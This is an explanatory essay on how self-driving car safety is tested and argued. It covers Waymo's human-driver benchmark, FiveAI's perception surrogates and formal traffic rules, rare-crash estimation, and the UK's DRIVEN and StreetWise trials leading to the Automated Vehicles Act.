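Waymo also judges its car against a model of a human driver. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the model is NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict). The tests cover conflicts that another road user starts. Engineers simulate the car and the model in the same scenario and compare how often each collides and how often the collision would injure someone.

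The result depends heavily on how quickly the model responds. Its designers fitted its response times to those of people who were watching the road when a conflict arose. Response time increases linearly with ramp-up time, roughly how long the danger takes to become obvious. People respond sooner to a car that suddenly brakes hard than to one that drifts slowly out of its lane. Waymo can make the standard stricter or looser by changing the line's starting value, similar to choosing a faster or slower group of drivers.

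Suppose the pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 mph, with the same braking as before. A reference driver who responds in 0.5 seconds stops in time, and one who responds in 0.8 seconds hits her at about 7 mph. If Waymo's car also hits her at 7 mph, it does worse than the first driver and the same as the second. The safety claim therefore depends on the response time chosen for the reference driver, and an outsider needs to know that time to interpret the result.

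A benchmark driver such as NIEON should never be drunk or looking at a phone, because otherwise the car would only have to beat bad driving. Simulated traffic, however, should include drunk and distracted drivers about as often as the real road does, because traffic made up of NIEON drivers would be too easy to drive in. The NIEON method doesn't cover conflicts that the car itself starts, such as pulling out into a gap that is too small.

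### Rare events and the proposed remedies

A model that learns from ordinary driving is least reliable in the rare situations that cause most of the harm. The cloned planner's failure rates in San Francisco are direct evidence of this. Adding a collision penalty helped the planner, but it would make simulated road users, who are already too careful, even more careful.

Testers can instead make a simulated car misbehave on purpose. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues steered one chosen car towards the car controlled by the planner. The two collided in 41.8% of runs, and unintended collisions occurred in only 7.0%. This is a form of falsification, so it doesn't show how often such collisions would happen in real driving. The simulated behaviour can also be hard to control. Lu, Zhu and Wang built simulated road users with separate settings for speed, acceleration, safety and keeping to the road. Their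 cars responded most strongly to the speed and acceleration settings, while safety was harder to control because the data contain so few collisions. In an early version, most of the cars satisfied the speed setting by stopping.

Importance weights can convert the results of dangerous tests into an estimated crash rate, but any error in the model of ordinary traffic carries over into the estimate. Suppose the true rate is ten crashes per million scenarios, half caused by ordinary misjudgements and half by distracted drivers. If the model makes distracted drivers five times too rare, each crash they cause gets a fifth of its proper weight, and the estimate settles at six per million.

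The missing probabilities therefore have to come from outside the ordinary recordings. Montali and colleagues suggest searching real driving for more close calls and collisions. A tester could also raise the response times in a model like NIEON to simulate a driver who reacts slowly, and use studies of real drivers to decide how often that driver should appear. This makes the movement somewhat less realistic, but an outsider can see and dispute the assumption.

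The other check is comparison with real roads, which works better for minor events than for serious ones. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles, including moments when a safety driver took over. Waymo simulated what the car would have done without the takeover, using models of human collision avoidance to move the other road users. If those models respond faster than real people, the simulated collision count is too low, and the error can't be found in road data because the takeover prevented the event. Ordinary American drivers would have about 12 reported crashes and 0.07 deaths over the same distance, so the mileage allows a rough check on minor collisions but not on fatal ones.

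## Component tests and formal rules: FiveAI's verification programme

Waymo can check its simulations against the millions of miles its own cars have driven, but FiveAI had no such record. TechHQ's *Driverless cars are being trialed in London* reported that five FiveAI vehicles were being tested in the boroughs of Bromley and Croydon. Much of FiveAI's published research is therefore about evidence that needs fewer miles, from tests of single components and from driving rules written precisely enough for a computer to check.

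### From a taxi service to a testing platform

FiveAI first planned to run its own fleet of shared self-driving cars for Londoners. McDonnell (2017), in *StreetWise gets in gear for self-driving projects in UK*, reported that the start-up had raised £14 million and that its software might one day drive taxi fleets and delivery vans.

The company gave up that plan after its StreetWise trial in 2019. Lewin interviewed FiveAI's chief executive, Stan Boland, for *Self-driving cars* (2020) in March 2020, just after the company raised $41 million. Boland expected about a dozen companies worldwide to assemble complete driving systems and said FiveAI would probably not be among them. It would instead license software for the hardest parts of the problem, including prediction, planning, verification and validation.

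Boland's explanation was mostly technical. Shadows, reflections and hidden objects confused the software, and the list of unusual situations was very long. He said the company now understood what safety would take "one to two levels deeper than what the literature says". Lewin also pointed to the competition. Waymo had announced $2.25 billion of new funding the day before, while FiveAI had raised $77 million in total. A year later Boland told PhocusWire that a global robotaxi business would take more than ten years and probably $10 billion. The technical and financial reasons are hard to separate, since much of that money would be spent on finding rare failures and proving that the system handles them.

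Expectations had also changed across the industry. *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads* (Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir, 2019), which FiveAI published, reported that several teams expected to have systems fit for cities within three to five years. By 2021 Boland was calling robotaxi goals over-optimistic. FiveAI kept its prototype driving system only to help develop a cloud platform on which carmakers could build and test their own. The platform had earned its first revenue.

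Bosch agreed to buy FiveAI in April 2022 for an undisclosed price. FiveAI then had about 140 staff at six British sites, and The Engineer reported that it had turned down two other bidders. Boland said FiveAI sold for scale, because Bosch had far more driving data and an established driver-assistance business.

The team still works on testing. Five, as the company now calls itself, says on its website that it leads cloud-based simulation work in the Automated Driving Alliance, a partnership between Bosch and Volkswagen's software company, Cariad. IPqwery's *Five AI Limited* lists 204 patent documents, the latest from July 2026. In one, a stand-in driving program steers the simulated car into the right situation, then hands control to the program being tested. Another describes a network that inserts objects into recorded sensor data, so engineers could add a pedestrian to a recording of a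 real drive.

A third filing deals with road users who may be hidden behind a parked van. The planner places imaginary road users at points in the hidden area, moves them forward as the car approaches, and plans for the possibility that one of them is real. Earlier work by FiveAI and Edinburgh used the behaviour of other drivers to infer whether someone was hidden. If an oncoming car slows beside the van for no visible reason, the program raises its estimate of the probability that somebody is behind the van. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022) reports that this method reduced collisions in simulation. The filings show what the team has worked on, though Bosch may not use all of it.

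### A fast substitute for a slow detector

Suppose engineers want to run the parked-van scenario a million times with different speeds and positions. To include perception, the simulator has to generate a full lidar scan for every frame, and the detector has to process it. Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (2021), in *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*, timed these two steps at 1.64 seconds per frame on a laptop processor, including 1.51 seconds for the detector. At that speed, simulating a ten-minute drive at 20 frames a second would take about five and a half hours.

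FiveAI's answer was a surrogate model that reproduces the detector's output, including its mistakes, without processing a scan. Researchers also call this a perception error model. For each object the surrogate receives a short list of facts:

- position and orientation
- speed and rate of turn
- type and size
- the percentage of the object hidden from the sensor

The simulator already has nearly all of these. To find what percentage of an object is hidden, it fires a few simulated lidar rays at the object and counts how many reach it.

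To train the surrogate, the team ran the real detector on simulated drives and matched its detections to the objects that were actually there. Each object in each frame became one training example. The surrogate learned to output two things. The first is the probability that the detector finds the object, which statisticians call a Bernoulli distribution because there are only two outcomes. The second is a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) for the position that the detector reports, with a mean *μ* and a spread *σ* in each direction. Training reduces the loss

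−log *P*(what the detector did) + (*x* − *μₓ*)²/(2*σₓ*²) + (*y* − *μᵧ*)²/(2*σᵧ*²) + log(*σₓσᵧ*),

where *x* and *y* are the position the detector reported. The position terms count only if it found the object.

Suppose the surrogate gives a half-hidden pedestrian a 60% chance of detection and the real detector misses her. The first term of the loss is then −log 0.4, or 0.92. If the surrogate had given a 95% chance, it would be 3.0. For the position term, suppose the detector places a detected pedestrian 0.3 metres from the surrogate's mean in one direction. A spread of 0.1 metres adds 2.2 to the loss, a spread of 1 metre adds 0.05, and a spread of 0.3 metres adds −0.7, the lowest possible value for that error. The loss is therefore lowest when the surrogate's spread matches the size of the detector's errors.

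In a test, the program makes a random draw for each object to decide whether the detector finds it and, if so, draws a position from the bell curve. The planner receives the result in the same form as a real detection. Engineers need to run the real detector only to produce training data. They can then reuse the surrogate with as many planners as they like, but a new version of the detector needs a new surrogate.

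### Two driving tests

Sadeghi and colleagues tested the surrogate in Carla, an open-source driving simulator. In the first test, the car uses adaptive cruise control to follow a fast vehicle, which suddenly moves into the next lane and reveals a parked car. The researchers compared the surrogate with three cruder substitutes. One used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict missed detections, but gave exact positions for the objects it detected. Another added random errors to the positions but never missed an object, and the third gave the planner the true positions.

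| Source of the planner's detections | Hardest braking (1 = maximum) | Time of hardest braking | Average distance from the car's position with the real detector | Computing time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real lidar detector | 1 | 13.5 s | 0 | 1.644 s |
| Surrogate | 1 | 13.5 s | 0.4 m | 0.087 s |
| Logistic regression | 0.52 | 15.8 s | 1.6 m | 0.083 s |
| Random position errors | 0.38 | 19.0 s | 4.9 m | 0.023 s |
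| True positions | 0.09 | 19.9 s | 4.9 m | 0.022 s |

With true positions the car hardly needs to brake, because the planner learns of the parked car early. With the real detector it has to brake as hard as it can. Testing this planner with perfect perception would never reveal the emergency stop, but the surrogate reproduces it at the right moment. Adding random position errors made almost no difference, so missed detections caused the late braking. The detector found only 48% of the objects in the test data.

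The surrogate made the whole simulation about 19 times faster, which the paper rounds to 20, and the ten-minute drive would take about 17 minutes to simulate. Detectors normally run on graphics processors, where they are much faster, so the speedup would be smaller there. A developer who doesn't need graphics processors for perception also saves money.

The second test used the Carla leaderboard, a public set of urban and highway routes, and about 100 times as much driving as the first. It used a different detector, CenterPoint, which looked for both vehicles and pedestrians. The car hit other vehicles 60 times with the real detector, 63 times with the surrogate and 23 times with true positions. The surrogate was less accurate on the median time between collisions, which was 41 seconds with the real detector, 63 with the surrogate and 471 with true positions. These figures are very poor for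 any car, but the planner was simple, and the test was meant to check whether the surrogate fails in the same way as the detector.

Part of the remaining difference comes from false detections. The surrogate cannot produce them, because it starts from the objects that are really there and decides only whether the detector finds each one. The real detector sometimes mistook street furniture for a vehicle, which disrupted the planner. The car completed 82% of its routes with the real detector and 94% with the surrogate. False detections also affect safety, since a car that brakes for nothing may be hit from behind, and tests with this surrogate would not reveal that problem.

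The surrogate also handles each object separately, so it makes a separate draw for each of two people walking close together, even if the real detector tends to merge them into one. It treats each frame separately too, whereas a real detector that misses a cyclist in one frame will probably miss her in the next. The first detector and its surrogate were both trained on simulated lidar, so a close match between them is weak evidence of how the detector would behave on a real street.

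### Searching for a crash that almost never happens

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) dealt with the last of these problems by training their surrogate on real photographs. Their paper, *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, builds directly on the FiveAI surrogate, though it lists only their Edinburgh affiliation. They ran a camera-based detector on KITTI, a public collection of street images, and trained the surrogate on 37,498 labelled objects.

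Their simulated car follows another at 70 km/h, 15 metres behind. The front car stops abruptly, and the rear car makes an emergency stop if its detector reports an obstacle within 10 metres. They wrote the safety requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time:

always[0, *T*] (*d* ≥ 2).

In words, the distance *d* between the cars must never fall below 2 metres between the start of the test and time *T*. The formula also gives each run a score, called its robustness, which here is the smallest value of *d* − 2. If the closest the cars came was 3.1 metres, the run scores +1.1. If it was 1.4 metres, the run scores −0.6 and counts as a crash. A search program can use this score, like the miss distance, to guide its search towards failures.

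The detector found over 90% of objects on average, and a crash needs a long series of misses. If it missed 1% of the time and a crash took 20 misses in a row, the probability of a crash would be 10⁻⁴⁰. Plain simulation produced no crashes in 10,000 runs. Innes and Ramamoorthy used importance sampling instead, with a small network that set how often the detector failed at each distance between the cars. After ten rounds of training, the network barely changed the detector's accuracy when the cars were far apart and lowered it as they got dangerously close. Of the final 100 runs, 52 ended in a crash, and the weighted estimate of the crash probability was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

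For comparison, they tried a crude sampler that made the detector fail half the time at every distance. It caused more crashes, 77 in 100 runs, but its estimate was about 10⁻⁴⁸. Most of its crashes included many misses at distances where a miss made no difference, and each such miss made the run less likely in reality. With 1,000 runs the estimate rose to about 10⁻⁴⁴, still far too low.

Nobody can check the figure of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ directly, because no feasible number of plain simulations would contain a crash. The estimate also varied a lot between repetitions, with a standard error of about three-quarters of its value. A larger worry is that the surrogate's inputs include an object's type, position and degree of concealment, but not the weather or time of day, which Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge probably affect detection.

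Suppose a detector misses a car in 1% of frames in dry weather and 20% in wet weather, and 10% of driving is in wet weather. A surrogate with no information about the weather learns the average miss rate, 2.9%, and so estimates the probability of ten misses in a row at about 4 in 10¹⁶. The true probability is about 1 in 10⁸, more than 20 million times higher, because nearly all such runs happen in the rain. An omission like this can therefore make the estimate meaningless while barely affecting average accuracy, and a good score on ordinary test images would not reveal it.

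### A digital highway code

Most of what makes driving safe or unsafe is harder to write down than a two-metre limit. In a 2019 talk, *Towards a digital highway code*, Iain Whiteside, FiveAI's director of assurance, proposed translating the UK's Highway Code into rules that a machine could check and a person could still read. He outlined a safety argument in which the car follows the digital code inside its ODD, detects when it is leaving the ODD, and can then bring itself to a safe state.

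Some rules in the Highway Code translate readily into formal rules, such as the two-second gap to the vehicle ahead, which drivers should at least double on wet roads. Others rely on judgement, such as going "slowly" near a school or taking "extra care" around cyclists in bad conditions. Hawasly and colleagues cite Rule 163, on overtaking, which tells drivers to return to the left "as soon as you can but do not cut in". These two instructions conflict, and a human driver compromises between them.

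Drivers also depart from the Highway Code in ordinary driving. In an interview on the podcast *Building Better Systems*, Iain Whiteside gave the example of narrow British roads with parked cars, where drivers flash their headlights to let each other through. The code tells drivers not to use headlights this way. A car that strictly obeyed the code, and assumed that everyone else did, would misunderstand the signal.

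Researchers formalise such rules in two steps. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) calls them codification, which turns the rule into a logical formula, and concretisation, which gives each term a measurable meaning. For Rule 163, codification might produce "after overtaking, return to the left within *t* seconds, and never return with a gap smaller than *g*". Concretisation then sets values for *t* and *g*, which the Highway Code does not specify.

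### A safe following distance, with numbers

The two-second rule is a good example because it looks complete. If *g* is the gap in metres and *v* the car's speed in metres per second, the formula for a dry road is

always (*g* ≥ 2*v*).

The car must stay two seconds behind the vehicle in front, which is 27 metres at 30 mph and 63 metres at 70 mph. On a wet road the gap becomes four seconds, so the distances double. A program can check this at every instant of a simulated drive.

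But a planner can fail this test without doing anything wrong. If another car pulls in 30 metres ahead on a motorway, the rule is broken at once. Whiteside's team therefore wrote rules about what the car must do next. In his example, the car has half a second to start braking and about three seconds to restore a safe gap. One way to write this is

always (cut-in → within 0.5 s (braking until, within 2.5 s, *g* ≥ safe gap)).

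The arrow means "if the first happens, the second must follow". The formula doesn't require braking if the gap is already safe, and it doesn't specify how hard the car should brake, so different planners can pass in different ways.

How hard the car has to brake depends on how "safe gap" is defined. Suppose the car is doing 70 mph, the other driver is doing 60 mph, and the gap is 30 metres. If a safe gap is two seconds, the car has to brake at about 5.7 metres per second squared and will be down to 38 mph when the three seconds are up. That is close to an emergency stop on a motorway with traffic behind.

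Alternatively, a safe gap could be the distance the car needs to avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes. With a reaction time of half a second and both vehicles braking at 6 metres per second squared, this is

safe gap = 0.5*v* + (*v*² − *u*²)/12,

where *u* is the other vehicle's speed. The planner can now meet the same rule by braking at about 1.2 metres per second squared, which passengers would hardly notice. The logic is identical in the two cases, and only the definition of one term has changed. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, uses a more detailed calculation of the second kind. Hawasly and colleagues agree with its aims but wanted rules that could express more than these minimum distances.

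When both vehicles are travelling at 60 mph, the second definition allows a gap of only 13 metres, compared with 54 under the two-second rule. It also assumes that both can brake equally hard. If the car can brake at only 5 metres per second squared while the vehicle ahead can brake at 6, the car needs a gap of 25 metres. A planner that kept exactly 13 metres would satisfy the formula at every instant and still hit the vehicle in front if both braked as hard as they could.

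Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2022), in *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, found no consensus on how far, or in what way, automated vehicles should follow such rules. The people who need to settle this include regulators and lawyers who don't read temporal logic. Irvine (2023) therefore proposes a structured English precise enough to convert into logic. FiveAI also built a more readable language for its own rules.

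### What a formal check proves

Checking a rule against a simulated drive shows only whether that drive obeyed it. No matter how many drives pass, the zero-failure formula still allows for some failures.

FiveAI and Edinburgh researchers formally proved properties of GRIT, a program that predicts where other vehicles are heading. A formal proof covers every possible input. GRIT uses decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. The researchers converted the trees into logical statements and gave them to a solver, a program that either finds an input that violates a stated property or shows that none exists. For example, the property might be that GRIT never rates a car that has started to slow before a junction as less likely to turn than an otherwise identical car that has not. According to Hawasly and colleagues, GRIT was about as accurate as deep learning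 methods, so in this case using a model that could be verified sacrificed little performance.

The same approach is harder for a planner. FiveAI built one with hard constraints, so its path must avoid collisions and stay within the road edges, while comfort and progress are preferences. Engineers can add constraints written in temporal logic. The method was too slow for fast traffic, so the team trained a neural network to imitate it and added a quick step to correct the network's output. The correction restores some of the guarantees, but if it doesn't finish in time, the car may have a path that breaks a rule.

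Even a complete proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. Koopman and colleagues list five types of defect that a validation programme has to find: faults in the requirements, the design, the implementation, the test plan, and the way the system copes with bad inputs or broken parts. Requirements are faulty when engineers have specified the wrong thing or left something out. A proof that a planner keeps 13 metres back can rule out a design or implementation fault, but it cannot show that 13 metres is enough. Koopman and colleagues see road testing mainly as a way to discover requirements that nobody had thought of, such as how to handle odd road signs or drivers who behave strangely around an automated car, which is a different purpose from the one it had in the RAND calculation. Engineers then turn each discovery into new requirements or simulated tests.

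The proof also assumes that the planner's inputs are right. Whiteside described handling this with a contract between modules. The perception module might be specified to measure the distance to a nearby vehicle to within 1 metre, or 10 metres in the rain, and the planner adds that margin to its gap. The 13-metre gap becomes 14 metres in the dry and 23 in the rain, before any allowance for a slippery road.

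Engineers can then prove that the planner is safe if perception errors stay within a set limit, but they need statistical evidence that the errors do stay within it. Suppose errors may exceed the limit in no more than one frame in a million. By the zero-failure formula, showing this at 95% confidence takes 3 million frames without a violation, or about 42 hours of driving at 20 frames a second. The real requirement is many times longer because successive frames are not independent. As with road miles, the count starts again after each update.

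## Public trials in Britain: what the government-funded consortia showed

FiveAI could test its planner against formal rules and surrogate models, but its cars eventually had to drive in traffic. The British government paid a large part of the cost of such trials. From 2015 it backed a series of consortia that put automated cars, pods and shuttles on public roads and paths. Two of the largest grew out of Oxford's robotics researchers and companies: DRIVEN brought together Oxbotica and the Oxford Robotics Institute, and StreetWise brought together FiveAI and the Torr Vision Group.

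### Grants, partners and a code of practice

The first competition, "Introducing driverless cars to UK roads", opened in 2014. A year later the transport and business departments set up a joint team, the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CCAV), to run the policy, while Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, ran the competitions and paid the grants. CCAV's *UK Connected & Autonomous Vehicle Research & Development Projects 2018* (2018) reports more than 70 projects with over 200 partners. By then the government had put in £120 million and industry £68 million.

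Officials called this matched funding, but the grant for DRIVEN covered £8.6 million of the £12.4 million in proposed costs, or 69%, according to the award list in Innovate UK's *Connected and Autonomous Vehicles 2* (2017). Innovate UK offered to cover half the costs of large companies, 70% of Oxbotica's because it was smaller, and all the costs of the university and the public bodies.

Each consortium mixed organisations that would not normally work together, because a trial on a public road needs a council to agree to the route, an insurer to provide cover, and somebody to check the safety arrangements.

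Britain regulated testing lightly. In July 2015 the Department for Transport (DfT) published a code of practice that asked for a trained driver or operator, in or out of the vehicle, who could take control at any time, and for a recorder that logged who or what was driving. The code was not law, and a company that followed it and obeyed ordinary traffic law needed no special permit to begin testing. The later edition, DfT's *Code of Practice*, describes compliance as "one of many possible steps" to reduce risk.

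The table lists the main projects. Most of the money figures come from CCAV's booklet. Where a project had published little beyond its plans, the last column gives the plan.

| Project and dates | Lead and main partners | Public money | Vehicles and places | Main public result, or plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATEway, 2015–2018 | TRL (the Transport Research Laboratory), University of Greenwich, Royal College of Art | £5.3m | Shuttle, grocery delivery and valet parking in Greenwich | Research on attitudes; "over 32,000" members of the public involved |
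| UK Autodrive, three years to autumn 2018 | Arup, with Milton Keynes, Coventry and carmakers | Part of £19.4m, which includes industry's share | Connected and automated cars, and low-speed pods, in Milton Keynes and Coventry | Planned public demonstrations and attitude surveys |
| VENTURER, July 2015–July 2018 | Atkins and nine others | Part of a £5m programme | Driving simulator and controlled roads in south-west England | Tests of planned handovers between car and driver |
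| HumanDrive, from 2017 | Nissan, Hitachi, Leeds and Cranfield universities | £8.8m | Nissan cars on country roads, A-roads and motorways | Planned a final drive of about 200 miles in live traffic |
| DRIVEN, 2017–2019 | Oxbotica, Oxford Robotics Institute, AXA XL, Nominet, TRL | £8.6m | Four cars in the final demonstration; Oxford and London | Takeovers "rarely" needed; a route-risk tool |
| StreetWise, passenger trial October–November 2019 | FiveAI, Torr Vision Group, Direct Line, TRL | £12.8m | Converted Ford Mondeos between Croydon and Bromley | 96% of passengers rated the trip positively; a shortened safety case |
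| OmniCAV, 2018–2020 (planned) | Latent Logic at the start | £2.7m | Simulator built from a loop of real roads | Planned scenario library, to be checked against public roads |
| Project Endeavour, 2019–2021 | Oxbotica, DG Cities, Immense, TRL | Part of the cost, from CCAV | Six vehicles; trials in several cities, including Oxford and London | Free public rides in Greenwich; safety guidance for later trials |

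### DRIVEN

In its proposal, Oxbotica's consortium promised to end the project with an unprecedented drive between Oxford and London, in which six Level 4 cars would cooperate with one another in live traffic on city streets and motorway. Graeme Smith of Oxbotica said on the government's Industrial Strategy blog that the cars would share information to improve one another's behaviour, and that most other British trials had used single vehicles.

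Insurance was central to the plan, and the insurer XL Catlin, later AXA XL, had a £1.9 million share of the work. The partners wanted to assess risk in real time and use the result to decide whether a car could start driving itself. This resembles the Mobile Robotics Group's "autonomy on offer", which based that decision on a detector's past record rather than on insurable risk. Paul Newman said the trial would not have been possible without insurance, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Autonomous vehicles potentially worth 'trillions'*.

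The driving that followed was more modest. TRL's *DRIVEN Autonomous Vehicle Trials* (2019) describes how, after trials in Oxford, the cars repeatedly mapped streets in Hounslow, west London, at different hours and in different seasons. In the last public trials, in the first week of October 2019, four cars drove among other traffic around the Olympic Park in Stratford, east London, at up to 20 mph. The route included junctions, right turns and pedestrian crossings, and it rained heavily on some days.

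None of the published accounts of the DRIVEN project's outcome reports a motorway journey between London and Oxford. *Self-driving vehicles challenge*, from UKRI, the public body that funded the project, says that it ended in autonomous journeys "within London and Oxford". TRL's announcement of the finale, *DRIVEN project demonstrates driverless cars can operate safely in London* (2019), also describes routes inside the two cities, but claims that the cars exceeded the initial plan "in terms of complexity and achievement". Driving in Stratford may have been harder than driving on a motorway, but it was a different test from the one the consortium had proposed, and the published accounts don't explain the change.

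TRL's claim that the prototypes had succeeded "without the need for human input" also needs care. Smith was more guarded that month in the trade press, saying in TransportXtra's *DRIVEN self-driving trial runs ‘more smoothly than expected’* (2019) that the safety drivers rarely had to take over. He described one case in which a boy on a bicycle, looking at his phone, was riding towards a car on the wrong side of the road, "so we decided not to risk it".

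That was surely the right decision, but it meant nobody learned from the road what the car would have done. It might have stopped in time, or expected the boy to move over. Engineers could estimate this by replaying the recording in simulation, as Waymo did with its takeovers, but the result would depend on how the simulated boy behaved.

The public accounts don't include the mileage, the number of takeovers or the safety case. TRL reviewed the safety case, and an engineer sat beside the safety driver to watch the system, so the consortium must have had much of this information.

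### StreetWise

FiveAI's project had the larger grant and a bolder aim. According to its entry in the CCAV booklet, it would show that the technology was "sufficiently mature to be safe in urban environments". ITS International put the whole project at £23 million and said its goals included provisional regulatory approval for a shared commuter service.

In the autumn of 2019, passengers were invited to ride round a fixed loop. The route ran about seven miles from Croydon to Bromley and back, mostly on single-carriageway roads, with a 30 mph limit throughout. A safety driver and a test engineer sat in front.

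Unlike DRIVEN, StreetWise published a short version of its safety case, TRL's *StreetWise* (2019). FiveAI tested each new feature in simulation and on replays of earlier drives, then on a test track at Millbrook in Bedfordshire, then on the road without passengers. Before each change reached the public road, TRL assessed its safety and the insurer Direct Line assessed its liability. TRL also used police collision records to find dangerous points on the route. The project limited driving hours to prevent fatigue and had a plan to ground the whole fleet after a serious incident.

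The safety case lists the main operational risks, including passengers stepping out into the road, unsafe acts by other road users and a distracted safety driver. Its central argument is that the safety driver is "the primary mitigation for the risks that exist during automated operation". TRL therefore defended the claim that a modified Mondeo with two trained people in it was acceptably safe on this loop. That is reasonable to show before a trial, and much easier than showing that the automated driving system would be safe without them. A clean safety record would reflect the whole arrangement, including Ford's own driver-assistance features, which FiveAI left switched on.

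TRL's role was also awkward because it developed the safety case, acted as independent safety assessor and belonged to the consortium. Direct Line was a partner too, but as the insurer it stood to lose money if the assessment was wrong, so it had some incentive to check it.

FiveAI had a process for reporting every disengagement (each time the safety driver switched the automation off), but the published safety case contains no numbers from it. At that time, California required companies to report their test mileage and disengagements each year and put the reports online. Britain's code did not require this and relied on companies to keep the data and give it to the authorities after an incident.

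The published results were about passengers. TRL's *StreetWise reveals consumer confidence in autonomous vehicles* (2020) reported that 96% of participants rated the journey positive or very positive. People who dislike the idea of self-driving cars are less likely to accept an invitation to ride in one, and every participant rode with two staff in the front, so the figure shows that people who were willing to take a supervised ride found it pleasant.

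### Too few miles, and a person in the way

Neither project could have measured crash risk, as RAND's arithmetic shows. If all four cars in Stratford had driven at their top speed of 20 mph for eight hours a day for seven days, they would have covered about 4,500 miles, which is certainly more than they did. Human drivers would have about 0.009 crashes over that distance, at the American rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. A week without a crash would therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only crash rates above roughly 350 times the human rate.

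The StreetWise trial ran for longer. If five cars had each driven the 14-mile loop five times a day, every day for two months, they would have covered about 21,000 miles. Human drivers would average 0.04 crashes over that distance.

Even this generous reading is doubtful, because a car can have a clean record under a safety driver and still be dangerous on its own. Suppose the safety driver takes over once every 50 miles. If one takeover in 100 prevented a crash, the car alone would crash every 5,000 miles, about 100 times as often as people do. If only one in 10,000 did, the car alone would be about as safe as an ordinary driver. The log of takeovers would look the same in both cases. Cautious safety drivers also take over more often, which makes a company's car seem worse.

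A trial can still find faults, which takes far fewer miles than estimating a rate. CCAV's booklet reports one of its more useful findings in the entry for a small feasibility study with Navtech Radar, which had a public grant of about £50,000. Trials by the Oxford Robotics Institute had found that automated pods were "effectively blind at junctions" and could not detect pedestrians round corners or in bad weather, so the institute and Navtech set out to build a radar for them. Koopman and colleagues recommend using road testing in this way. The large consortia must have found many such problems, but their public reports hardly mention any.

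The trials were better suited to testing the systems and procedures around the car. DRIVEN's partners tested secure data transfer between the cars and the outside world, and TRL measured how well the cars exchanged data with traffic control systems. TRL also built a tool to help Oxford and the London boroughs choose routes, and worked with insurers on the evidence they would need to price a policy. VENTURER had tested planned handovers, the weak point of the shared-driving system that Gurău and colleagues tried in Milton Keynes. A few thousand miles can be enough for these purposes, since a procedure that doesn't work usually fails early.

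Oxbotica's next consortium, Project Endeavour, gave the public free rides in Greenwich with a coordinated fleet of six vehicles, according to Computer Weekly's *Project Endeavour concludes with autonomous vehicle passenger rides in London*. A separate strand of the project turned the safety preparations into a handbook that other companies could follow, TRL's *Assuring the Safety of Connected and Automated Vehicle Trials*.

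### From safety cases to the Automated Vehicles Act

The safety documents linked to the trials have lasted longer than the vehicles. When DfT revised the code of practice in 2019, it cited lessons from real trials and added detail on safety cases. The University of Oxford's claim that the code goes back to an "Oxford Safety Case" fits this revision better than the original 2015 code. The British Standards Institution then issued PAS 1881, a specification that TRL wrote for the safety cases of trials. Zenzic, which coordinates Britain's test sites, traces PAS 1881 to a framework that TRL began in 2015, and TRL says that it drew on lessons from DRIVEN. Warwick Manufacturing Group, one of the StreetWise partners, produced a companion specification for describing an ODD, PAS 1883.

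These documents govern trials in which a person is in charge of the vehicle. Removing that person needed new law, because British road law makes a human driver responsible for safe driving. CCAV asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission to review that law. They consulted three times between 2018 and 2020, received 404 written responses, and recommended an act under which vehicles would be checked before and after they were allowed to drive themselves.

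The Automated Vehicles Act, which Parliament passed in May 2024, allows the government to authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. Ministers must set out how they will judge safety in a statement of safety principles. These principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that Britain's roads are safer with the vehicles than without them.

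British traffic law has long used the phrase "careful and competent". A person commits careless driving by falling below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. This human benchmark is stricter than the average crash rate, which includes crashes by drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and it resembles Waymo's NIEON model.

A careful-driver standard is also harder to measure against, since nobody keeps crash statistics for careful drivers alone. If they crash half as often as the average driver, the distance self-driving cars must cover to show they match them doubles, to about 3.2 million miles without a reported crash or 550 million without a death. No British trial came near either figure. The statement of safety principles will therefore have to rest largely on other evidence, or on mileage from abroad, where driving conditions are different.

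The Act also created a permit scheme for passenger services. A permit lets an operator run something like a taxi or bus without a driver, and lifts the taxi, private hire and bus rules that assume there is one. A taxi-like service needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. Permits last up to five years. In June 2025 the government said it would bring forward the first driverless pilots to spring 2026, and that it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

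### London in the autumn of 2026

Wayve and Uber opened a service in London in September 2026 with supervised cars. For passengers, it is much like FiveAI's ride from Croydon to Bromley seven years earlier, although customers now come through an ordinary ride-hailing company instead of a closed list. Wayve's end-to-end driving software is very different from FiveAI's modular stack. Waymo said in October 2025 that it planned to offer driverless rides in London during 2026, which, unlike supervised rides, need a permit.

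Public funding continues through Innovate UK's *CAM Pathfinder* grant programme, which is also paying for Five's simulation work. One current round funds projects that had to start by June 2026 and must end by May 2028.

A continuing service can collect far more mileage than a one-week demonstration. If the London fleet grew to 100 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, it would cover 1.6 million miles in about 160 days. If there were no reported crashes, that would be enough, by the zero-failure formula, to compare the fleet's rate of reported crashes with the average human rate. The comparison would again be for the car and its safety driver together. To say anything about the car alone, Wayve would have to publish a record of the safety drivers' takeovers, estimate what would have happened without each one, and explain how it modelled other road users.

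## Commercial operation on closed sites: Oxa, formerly Oxbotica

While Wayve and Waymo work on driving in London, Oxa, which led DRIVEN and Project Endeavour, now concentrates on ports, airports, warehouses and solar farms. A vehicle there may repeat one short route all day at low speed, often on private land, so its safety should be easier to demonstrate than a taxi's. Oxa has been slow to turn this into a large business, and it publishes very little of the safety evidence it could collect at these sites.

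### From any vehicle anywhere to one vehicle on one route

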